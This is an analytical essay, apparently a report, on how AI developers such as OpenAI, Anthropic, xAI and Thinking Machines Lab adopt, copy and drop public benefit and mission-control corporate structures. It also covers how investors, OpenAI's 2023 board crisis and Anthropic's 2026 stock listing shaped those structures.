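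Two out of eight is a far higher share than 4 out of 96, but the institute chose its eight companies because they matter to AI safety. The comparison is therefore good evidence about who controls the leading developers, but not about what a typical founder does. Three of the eight are also Chinese, so the American forms were never an obvious option for them.

### The companies one by one

The table covers the best-known developers and some of the most highly valued newcomers. A company marked "Not established" may still have one of these structures, because private companies seldom publish their charters and a startup can become a PBC without telling anyone except its shareholders and the state.

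| Developer | Structure | Date adopted | Latest known status | Control body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit; then capped profit; then PBC under a nonprofit | 2015; 2019; October 2025 | PBC | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC; trust added later | 2021; 2023 | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation | April 2023 | Ended the status in May 2024; SpaceX bought the company in February 2026 | None |
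| Inflection AI | PBC | 2022 | Not established | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | By February 2025 | PBC at its launch | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | None | Google has owned it since 2014 | None |
| Meta | Ordinary company | None | Ordinary company | None |
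| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | For-profit companies | None | For-profit companies | None known |
| Mistral, Moonshot AI | Private companies; any mission status not established | Not established | Not established | None known |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | 2014 | Nonprofit | Its own board |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | 2025 | Nonprofit | Its own board |
| Ineffable Intelligence, humans&, Ricursive Intelligence | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

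*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report from the month of Anthropic's listing, confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI were both public benefit corporations at that time. The entries below these two companies are less certain.

Thinking Machines Lab is the newest company in the table confirmed to have launched as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a status reported by eWeek. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, introduced it in February 2025 with about 30 employees, several of them also from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). Nothing published about the launch describes an outside body with power over its board, so on present evidence the company adopted the legal form without taking control away from its founders and investors.

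Ilya Sutskever, another former OpenAI leader, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company promises on its website that its business model keeps safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Weiss thinks this might point to a structure like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but the promise alone isn't enough to count Safe Superintelligence as an adopter. A founder who holds most of the votes in an ordinary company could make the same promise, and so could a company with patient investors and no product to sell.

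Being a public benefit corporation can matter little when a company's most valuable assets are its people, as was the case at Inflection AI. Inflection started as a public benefit corporation in 2022 under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and much of the staff to build its own consumer AI products, without needing to buy Inflection or change its charter. Inflection's directors still had a duty to balance profit against a public benefit, but most of the work had moved to an ordinary company.

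The two nonprofits in the table avoid the problem of investor control because they have no investors. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute for AI in 2014, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in 2025. Both resemble OpenAI in its first four years. OpenAI later ran a large investor-funded business under its charity, the arrangement that makes nonprofit control an issue, and neither of these nonprofits has done so.

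A developer outside the United States would normally have to set up an American company to become a PBC, but some countries have their own forms. France, for example, has let companies register as a *société à mission*, with a stated public purpose, since 2019. It is unclear whether Mistral, the main French developer, has ever used this form.

The newest labs would best show whether these structures are becoming normal, because their founders chose a legal form after OpenAI and Anthropic had become famous. Tech Jacks Solutions, drawing on figures from BestBrokers and Crunchbase, puts Ineffable Intelligence ($5.1 billion), humans& ($4.5 billion) and Ricursive Intelligence ($4 billion) at the top of the AI startups that first reached a $1 billion valuation in 2026. Their legal forms are not established. The evidence so far is compatible with all three being PBCs, which would make the form look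 close to standard for ambitious new labs, or with none being PBCs, which would make Thinking Machines Lab look like an exception.

### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

xAI is the clearest case of a company that adopted the legal form and then left it. According to the Future of Life Institute, it incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company and amended its charter in April to become a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". As Chen and Mezzanotti point out, benefit corporation laws commonly use that phrase themselves. xAI's purpose therefore committed it to nothing about AI in particular, whereas Anthropic's charter at least names the technology it is supposed to develop responsibly.

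The public learned of xAI's benefit corporation status in December 2023, when The Information reported on a Nevada filing from late November and presented xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic. The filing probably repeated a status xAI had held since the spring. The Decoder told readers to expect a yearly public report on xAI's impact. Unlike Delaware, Nevada requires benefit corporations to make their annual reports public. They may leave out only directors' pay and financial or proprietary information.

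In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended its status as a benefit corporation without announcing it. In Nevada a company can elect this status and later end it. State law defines a benefit corporation as one that has elected to come under the relevant chapter and whose status "has not been terminated".

xAI still called itself a benefit corporation in court after it had dropped that status in May 2024. It did so in November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, and again in May 2025. Musk was trying at the time to stop OpenAI from moving away from its nonprofit aims. Perhaps xAI's lawyers copied an old description from one document to the next. The change became public only in August 2025. By then outsiders had been wrong about xAI's legal form for about fifteen months, after being right about it for about five, from December 2023 to May 2024.

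The Grunin Center found no comprehensive public list of benefit corporations in Nevada or Delaware, so checking xAI's status meant looking up the company's own filings, which few people do when they think they already know a company's status.

The mistake affected what people believed about the whole industry. In May 2025 Sam Altman defended OpenAI's plan to become a PBC by calling the form "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs" and naming Anthropic and xAI. xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation a year earlier. Chen and Mezzanotti repeat the remark in their 2026 paper, and Weiss, writing the same year, still includes xAI among examples of well-known benefit corporations.

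*From Algorithms to Altruism*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, had drawn a similar conclusion. It calls xAI's structure "far from unusual for an AI startup" and part of a growing trend, and gives Anthropic and OpenAI as further examples. It describes OpenAI's conversion as a plan, so it apparently appeared after xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status. If so, Anthropic was the only one of the three that was a benefit corporation at the time.

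None of this proves that the form is out of favour. Thinking Machines Lab had adopted it by the time Altman spoke, so he could have named that company instead. But lists of adopters keep growing if nobody removes the companies that drop the form, and companies have good reason to publicise taking on a mission but not abandoning it. Any count based on launch announcements, including several rows of the table above, may therefore include another company that, like xAI, has since dropped the form.

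Musk merged xAI with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX can now choose xAI's directors, and it is also the shareholder best placed to enforce any duty they owe. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation when it was sold, its directors could have weighed the public interest against the price, but they would not have had to refuse the sale. A trust or foundation that had appointed most of xAI's directors could have stopped the sale to SpaceX, because mergers need the board's approval.

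### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to regain some of their independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure for their research and that one option was a form used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, which was close to OpenAI's founding argument.

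Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. Instead, a board would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The board could advise but had no effective control, because it could not appoint DeepMind's directors and most of its members were senior executives at Google, whose power the founders had wanted to limit. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

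The timing of the request largely explains why it failed. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic knew about outside control before they bought in and could decline to invest. DeepMind's founders were negotiating after Google had bought the company, so Google would have had to give up control it had already paid for. The founders could threaten to leave, but they had no votes or shares to bargain with.

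An owner could still create such a structure voluntarily, and one refusal doesn't prove that every large company would refuse. But neither Google nor Meta has put its AI research under an outside body, and both are wealthy enough to do without the investors such a body might deter. This suggests that the need to raise money only partly explains why companies avoid these structures. Owners who don't need outside capital may prefer to keep control.

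Google DeepMind still states a mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, quotes this aim alongside very similar wording from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing in the three statements shows which company has a foundation, which has a trust and which has neither. Ortutay recalls that Google had earlier given its motto "Don't Be Evil" a prominent place in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, though the words were not legally binding.

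The number of adopters probably understates how many founders have wanted such a structure. The Journal reported DeepMind's attempt only after the negotiations had failed, and other founders may have raised the idea with an owner or investor and dropped it in private.

### How far each part has spread

According to Weiss, OpenAI and Anthropic departed from normal startup practice in their legal form, their limits on investors' profits and their transfer of control to outsiders without a financial interest. These three departures have fared differently.

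The benefit corporation has spread further than the other structures. Five of the American developers in the table have been benefit corporations at some point: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Inflection and Thinking Machines Lab. One of the five is known to have dropped the form. It is now a familiar choice among well-funded American labs that start out independent, but it is still unusual among AI startups in general. None of the large technology companies use it, and neither do the main Chinese developers whose legal form is known.

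OpenAI was the only prominent company to cap what founders, investors and employees could earn, and it removed the cap in 2025. None of the other for-profit companies in the table is known to have adopted one. Weiss describes such caps as practically unheard of among startups.

Weiss (2026) names only OpenAI and Anthropic as famous examples of startups that have used outside control, and no later adopter is known. The outside bodies at the two companies also differ. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much adoption reflects the idea's appeal and how much it reflects the companies' particular history and bargaining power.

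Founders could adopt a weaker form of the idea. Weiss describes a range from full control, through a veto over particular decisions, to a purely advisory role. OpenAI and Anthropic each had to build their own controlling body, but Weiss suggests that if enough startups wanted outside control, professional bodies might appear that held such powers in several companies at once, at a lower cost to each.

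## Why founders copy each other's structures

Former leaders or co-founders of OpenAI started Anthropic, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and a co-founder of DeepMind started Inflection AI. All four companies have been benefit corporations at some point. Founders may be imitating successful rivals, bringing an idea from a shared employer, or seeking the same good reputation. Each cause would leave different evidence. An imitator adopts a structure after a prominent company has done so, and often cites that company. If founders bring the idea from a former employer, companies started by its former staff should tend to adopt the structure whether or not it has worked. A company seeking a good reputation would probably advertise its structure.

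### OpenAI's appeal to its peers

The most direct evidence of imitation is OpenAI's explanation of why it wanted to become a PBC. In a letter to employees published in May 2025, Sam Altman cited Anthropic, xAI and the clothing company Patagonia as precedents (OpenAI, 2025). He argued that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one project looked likely to dominate AI, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". OpenAI would therefore move to a normal capital structure in which everyone held stock.

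Altman's letter describes the kind of uncertainty that DiMaggio and Powell expect to lead to copying. He wrote that OpenAI's founders started without a product or business model in mind and "did not really know how AGI was going to get built". Nobody could show that a PBC would govern AI development better than the old structure, so OpenAI pointed to what its peers had done. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also called the PBC "a more understandable structure". Investors already knew the form from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), and it put no limit on their returns.

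The letter is better evidence of what OpenAI thought would persuade people than of why it chose the form, because OpenAI had announced the plan five months earlier and had financial reasons for it. OpenAI also copied selectively, taking the legal form and the ordinary shares but keeping its nonprofit in control instead of creating an independent trust like Anthropic's.

Altman called the public benefit corporation (PBC) "standard" among AI labs based on two examples, one of which, xAI, had already given up the status. People can assert a norm before it exists because the claim is easy to make and few listeners will check it. The claim can also help create the norm. If investors and officials come to believe that serious labs are PBCs, the next founder who chooses an ordinary company will have to explain why. OpenAI's own conversion in October 2025 then gave founders a much larger example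 than xAI.

### The people who left OpenAI

Anthropic began in early 2021 with seven people who had left OpenAI together. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei said the group wanted to make a "focused research bet" with people who shared its view of AI safety. Dario Amodei has since put more weight on distrust. According to The Decoder, he says he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere. Business Today (2026) reported that he told a Bloomberg interviewer there was no point arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision". A Wall Street Journal article in To Vima adds that personal wounds played a part. None of these reasons concerns OpenAI's legal form.

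The founders' experience at OpenAI still influenced what they built. Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits OpenAI to developing AI safely, and TIME reports that the founders' time there made them want to do things differently. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), Daniela Amodei said they had considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. They chose a public benefit corporation (PBC) because it could sell shares and gave them some protection from shareholder lawsuits if they held back a model they weren't sure was safe. She cited Patagonia and the shoe company Toms as precedents.

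Anthropic therefore kept OpenAI's aim but rejected its form. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised the company on its early governance, told TIME that to his knowledge nobody had tried anything exactly like the trust it added in 2023. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried says that OpenAI freely chose only its original nonprofit form and then had to adapt it when it needed money, whereas Anthropic's founders could have chosen any structure.

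Founders who left OpenAI in later years copied less of its structure. Mira Murati's co-founders at Thinking Machines Lab had all worked at OpenAI, as had 20 of its first 30 or so researchers, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. The company became a public benefit corporation (PBC), but the control terms it discussed with investors in 2025 favoured its founder. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board with four other directors, for example, she would have five of the nine votes and could win every decision alone.

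According to Gioino's description of a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter, neither Murati nor Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, gave outsiders the power to override investors. Both had seen the board that controlled OpenAI up close, and Sutskever had sat on it. A shared background at OpenAI may help explain why a founder chooses a PBC, but it does not reliably lead to another trust or foundation. A proper test would compare all the companies that former OpenAI staff have started, including ordinary ones that get little coverage, with other AI startups.

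### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, from the board, and he quit the company. The four remaining directors were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That day Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them.

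By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it too. Venture investors were considering legal action, and some customers approached Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, in case OpenAI collapsed. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

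The board kept its legal power throughout those five days, including the power to choose a new chief executive, but it could not make employees stay. Many of them held valuable equity, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere else to work. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

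Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 complicates the common description of Altman's dismissal as a clash between safety and profit. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that he was at times deceptive and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever did connect Altman's conduct with safety, saying it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The episode therefore tested whether a mission-bound board could remove a popular leader it distrusted, not whether it could stop a dangerous product.

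Some observers concluded that these boards are dangerous to a company. In their letter, staff alleged the directors had said that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. A charity might defend that position, since its duty is to the mission, but few investors could accept it. Ibrahim Ajami, who runs venture investments at Mubadala Capital in Abu Dhabi, said at the time that the turmoil showed why "it's very difficult to underwrite these companies today".

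Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that mission guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's hurt investors and defeated their own purpose. Ben & Jerry's was the only earlier company they found with "self-appointed mission guardians" who could override investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value over the following months, and in 2022 it overruled the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while the directors who had worried about safety left. Two failures are a small sample, though, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had never acted.

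Others concluded that the board's formal power was weak. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the nonprofit as "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Gadinis (2026) tells law students that such a board keeps formal control "until investors overwhelm it". Toner and McCauley themselves later wrote in The Economist that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and called on governments to act. Sutskever told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), though his stake of about $7 billion gave him reasons to want the company to survive.

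Both conclusions fit the facts, because the board had enough power to endanger a company worth $80 billion but not enough to decide who would lead it. Either one gives a founder a reason not to create a control body, but not a reason to avoid a plain PBC, whose shareholders still choose the directors.

Anthropic had created its trust before the dismissal, so the trust cannot have been a response to it. But the episode changed how the company explained the trust. Investors and clients spent that weekend asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, partly because directors elected by the trust still owe duties to stockholders. TIME observed that this also implies a limit on the trust, since the directors it elects will face much the same incentives as the other directors. Dario Amodei said that watching OpenAI's crisis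 made him feel that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach".

Murati's proposed board vote would rule out a repeat of OpenAI's November 2023 crisis, but no public statement confirms that the crisis prompted it. The venture investor Greg Sands offered a different explanation in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025). He said that such a vote stops investors from taking over as they collect board seats in successive funding rounds, and he had seen the same provision in another deal that month. OpenAI itself kept the power that had caused the crisis. Fried thinks the Foundation's current directors are hardly more constrained than the directors were in 2023, although he expects them to be cautious.

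### Hiring and customers

A mission-bound structure might help a company recruit researchers who worry about AI and win customers who want a supplier they can trust. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* described the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a bet that trust would decide which AI products people use. xAI's behaviour doesn't fit that explanation well, because a company that wanted credit for its structure would have announced it, and the public learned of xAI's only from a news report months after the company adopted it.

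Anthropic does sell itself on trust. The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima says that its brand strategy presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Dario Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", but he was explaining the appeal of safety work on the models, not of the company's structure. Clients' questions to Israel in November 2023 suggest that at least some of them saw an unusual structure as a risk to their supply.

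The evidence on hiring is also indirect. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture fund Variant, says that labs become PBCs partly to reassure recruits, and gives Jan Leike as an example. Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's safety team in May 2024, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. But he moved to the company with the weaker control body. At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company, while Anthropic's trust elected one director out of five. His public complaint was about OpenAI's culture. Similarly, according to Contrary Research, a former OpenAI employee said Murati's company appealed to people who liked research but were having to work on products.

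McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect nonprofit control to make recruitment harder if anything, because ordinary companies can offer higher pay and faster progress, which attract even engineers who worry about the risks. Recruitment is still a plausible reason for founders to copy these structures, but it hasn't been established that the structures help. No survey or hiring study seems to have separated the effect of legal form from the effects of pay, research freedom and the reputation of the people in charge. Researchers could test this by showing job applicants or corporate buyers descriptions of the same company that differ only in its legal form.

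### Whether founders choose the form because it is cheap

A simpler explanation is that founders adopt the PBC because it sounds good and commits them to little. Variant supports this view, though as an investor it has its own interest in how founders divide control. It cites a 2024 study by the legal scholar Jens Dammann of all 19 PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four required more than an ordinary majority of votes to weaken their stated mission. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of their charters, so they knew how to protect the mission but did not do it.

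The missions are often easy to satisfy. The food company Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits. Israel described the PBC form as "a flexibility, not a mandate". Managers might want that flexibility even if no other lab had it.

Adoption largely fits this explanation, since the PBC label has spread further than profit caps or outside control. Imitation alone would not predict such a sharp difference, because the more restrictive parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures were just as visible as the PBC label.

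Low cost alone is not enough to make founders choose the form, since only about 1% of new Delaware corporations use it. Low cost helps explain which part of the structure founders copy. Their careers better explain who copies it, because many of the known adopters came from OpenAI or DeepMind, where people had argued for years about who should control advanced AI.

Anthropic's trust is the main exception, because its founders accepted a real disadvantage when they did not have to. Fried says that needing the agreement of trustees or their directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. He thinks somebody may use a similar arrangement again if this one works for 10 or 15 years, but he does not expect it otherwise.

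## How investors and stock market listings change the structures

Founders can choose any legal form when starting a company, but keeping it is harder because AI developers have to raise money repeatedly and investors can ask for changes each time. This pressure helped end OpenAI's cap on returns, but both OpenAI and Anthropic still have a control body. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is the largest test so far of whether investors will invest in a company with one.

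### From computing costs to the charter

AI developers face pressure to raise money because they contract for computing power long before they have earned enough to pay for it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had raised $141 billion when it filed to go public, and the $131 billion it had on hand would cover only about a sixth of those commitments.

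Sums this large limit the choice of investors. A startup that needs $5 million can look for a few backers who share its aims. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) cites an estimate that impact investors, who want social results as well as profit, managed $502 billion in 2018. That total would not pay for Anthropic's computing. A leading AI developer therefore has to turn to ordinary funds, its own suppliers and eventually the public.

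Large investors negotiate terms. Before the listing, Anthropic's venture investors elected one director, and loops found that the charter triggered protections against dilution if this director did not approve certain share issues, such as a new employee stock plan. An earlier version of the charter gave the director more influence. Some decisions, listed in a secret agreement, needed the consent of either that director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, one more than the trust elects.

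Many of these terms end up in the charter. To sell a new class of shares, a company normally has to amend its charter with the approval of its board and shareholders, so a large funding round is also a chance to renegotiate who controls the company. The change can favour either side. Anthropic created the special stock for its trust when it closed a funding round, and Murati discussed her controlling board vote with investors during her own company's round.

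A stock market listing is usually the last easy chance to change how voting power is divided. When a company lists, venture investors' shares generally convert into ordinary shares and their special rights lapse. Founders who want lasting control have to write it into the charter before the listing, as Anthropic's founders did with Class F shares.

### What investors object to

Dorff and colleagues considered uncertainty about directors' duties a primary obstacle to wider use of the PBC. An investor can't easily predict how a board will balance profit against a public benefit. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the company's value as estimated by the board's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person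 to police a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have given weight to such doubts. That might have protected Twitter's users, but it could also have deprived shareholders of a very profitable sale.

Dorff and colleagues expected that lawsuits might clarify these duties. The July 2026 ruling on MPower, one of the companies in their sample, clarified one of them. It probably did not reassure many investors, because it gave directors more latitude when a company is sold.

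A limit on returns is a more direct problem. Venture investors expect most of their investments to do badly and rely on a few enormous successes, and a cap reduces the payout from those successes. Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of returning 30 times the money and a 90% chance of returning half of it. The expected return is 3.45 times the money. A cap at 10 times would lower it to 1.45 times, or 58% less, even though the cap applies in only one case out of ten.

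Shareholders generally do not favour the PBC form, according to Ortutay, because it gives the board more power than it gives them. Special voting rights for founders or a trust can leave ordinary shareholders with even less power. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. This was the widest range on its scorecard, and the score could fall much further than it could rise. PitchBook did not yet know whether the founders would have voting control or whether the trust would keep its status.

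Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some investors to "discount the stock", and said this status mattered more than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Legally, the foundation matters more, because OpenAI is also a PBC and its Foundation can replace the whole board. PBC status alone leaves that power with shareholders.

### What discount a control body would justify

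A reasonable discount depends on how often the control body is likely to act, how much profit it gives up and how long the loss lasts. An investor might value a company by adding up its future profits, discounted at a rate *k* of 5% a year after allowing for growth. Each year there is a probability *p* that the control body makes a decision that costs a share *s* of profit, such as holding back a new model.

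If each loss lasts one year, expected profit is lower by *p* × *s* in every year, and so is the value of the company. If the first such decision causes a permanent loss, perhaps because customers move to a rival and stay there, the discount is larger:

discount = *s* × *p*(1 + *k*) / (*k* + *p*)

The part after *s* is the share of the company's present value that comes, on average, after the control body has acted.

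| Yearly chance that the control body acts | Share of profit given up | Discount if the loss lasts one year | Discount if the loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 26% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that the discount depends heavily on how long the loss lasts. An investor has little reason to worry about a trust if they think a cautious lab can catch up after a delay, but should demand a large discount if they think a lab that falls behind never recovers.

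The calculation leaves out any benefit the control body brings to investors. By the same formula, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys the company reduces its value by 17.5%. A trust that reliably prevented such disasters could be worth more to shareholders than it cost them.

Anthropic's shareholders have also accepted a cost that is easier to measure. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund for public purposes, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic owns the fund, so shareholders bear the full cost only as the fund gives its assets away. If the fund eventually gives everything away, the first 5% will cost them nearly as much as the permanent loss in the table's first row. Anthropic announced the plan a month before it sold shares to the public.

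### Whether venture capital avoids PBCs

Dorff and colleagues obtained a full list of PBCs from Delaware and checked each company for investment between 2013 and 2019. They found 707 funding rounds in 295 companies. Most of the leading investors were conventional. The ten that took part in the largest rounds by total value included Google Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and SoftBank, and only one, Pierre Omidyar's firm, was an impact investor.

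However, PBCs raised less money per round. The study compared 345 PBC rounds with 21,984 rounds in which the same investors backed other companies, leaving out individual "angel" investors. The median seed round, raised soon after a company starts, was $1.6 million for PBCs and $1.82 million for the other companies. In later venture rounds, the median was $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for the others. Larger rounds were still less likely to involve a PBC after the researchers controlled for the company's age, its industry, the year and the funding stage.

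Investors may have limited their exposure to an unfamiliar form as the amounts grew. But the comparison covers only investors who had backed at least one PBC, so it excludes those most likely to avoid the form. It also can't show how many PBCs sought funding and failed to get it.

The newer study by Chen and Mezzanotti deals with the second problem by starting from all Delaware corporations, funded or not. Among companies formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other corporations. When the researchers excluded companies that had converted to or from the form and controlled for the year of incorporation, the gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points. It stayed about the same when they left out deals involving impact investors. PBCs' deals were also no smaller on average, at $20.3 million compared with $18.8 million for other companies.

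Chen and Mezzanotti's evidence on timing is more persuasive than the funding rates, because founders who choose the PBC form may differ from other founders in many ways. They identified 943 companies that became PBCs after they were founded. Of the 372 that raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later. By then, investors could usually have blocked the change, so they apparently had no strong objection to it.

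Some investors seem to value PBC status for its own sake. After a venture firm launched a fund with social aims, it became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year. More than 20 American states have restricted public investment funds, including the pension funds that supply much of venture capital's money, from considering social goals. After a state did so, the PBC share of venture deals there fell by 0.9 percentage points, a large drop when the average share was 1.2%. Neither effect would be likely if investors chose PBCs purely for higher returns.

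These studies suggest that the PBC label is not a major obstacle to raising venture capital, but neither tests the effect of outside control. Shareholders of an ordinary PBC still elect its directors, which Dorff and colleagues think gives investors considerable comfort. The amounts raised were also far smaller than those in AI. The largest round in the 2013 to 2019 data was $300 million, for the insurance company Lemonade, which is less than 1% of the $40 billion that OpenAI arranged to raise in 2025.

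### How OpenAI's return cap ended

When OpenAI proposed its restructuring in December 2024, it argued that investors were willing to back it but wanted conventional shares and a simpler structure in return for the amount of capital it now needed.

In spring 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

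OpenAI removed the cap but kept nonprofit control, and SoftBank invested anyway. OpenAI's value rose from about $500 billion at the recapitalization to $852 billion by June 2026, a figure CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

OpenAI's investors insisted on a restructuring but accepted one that left a nonprofit choosing every director. This is the clearest evidence that the cap on their returns bothered them more than nonprofit control did. A cap is certain to apply if the company succeeds spectacularly, while a nonprofit may never use its control. Investors may also have accepted nonprofit control only because they concluded from the events of November 2023 that OpenAI's board would not dare to use its power again.

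### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic calls its capital and governance structure "novel" on the cover of its prospectus and gives the structure its own section of risk warnings. The filing's risk warnings total 69,800 words, about 30% of the document (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). They include a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

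Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus treats harm to the public only as a risk to Anthropic. He proposes that public benefit corporations publish a second document describing the harms to everyone else. His description is fair, but a prospectus is meant to inform people buying shares. Anthropic warns them that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

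The governance warnings could help the trust later. If the board puts the mission ahead of profit and shareholders sue, they would find it hard to argue that the company had hidden this possibility, because it warned buyers about it.

### What the listing showed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors, and raised $81.3 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. The two sales together made this the largest listing on record, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

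The first trade the next day was at $111.50, but the shares closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price. Major American indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so a rising market doesn't explain the gain.

The listing showed that a company can raise a record sum while a trust elects most of its board, but it is much harder to tell what investors thought of the trust. A first-day gain measures the gap between the offer price and the market price, and buyers knew about the trust at both prices. Any discount they wanted for it was already in the $83. The price is also too volatile to reveal such a discount. A 6% discount would be about $5 a share, and Anthropic's shares lost more than $14 between the first trade and the close.

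Anthropic also listed with both the trust and founder control in place, so its share price doesn't isolate the effect of either. A rough comparison is SpaceX, which has no known control body and in which Musk held most of the votes while it was private. SpaceX sold shares at $135 in June 2026, and they closed 19% higher on the first day, close to Anthropic's 17%. Both listings suggest that buyers will accept a company whose founders dominate the vote. The similar gains aren't evidence that Anthropic's trust made no difference, because the two companies differ in almost every other respect.

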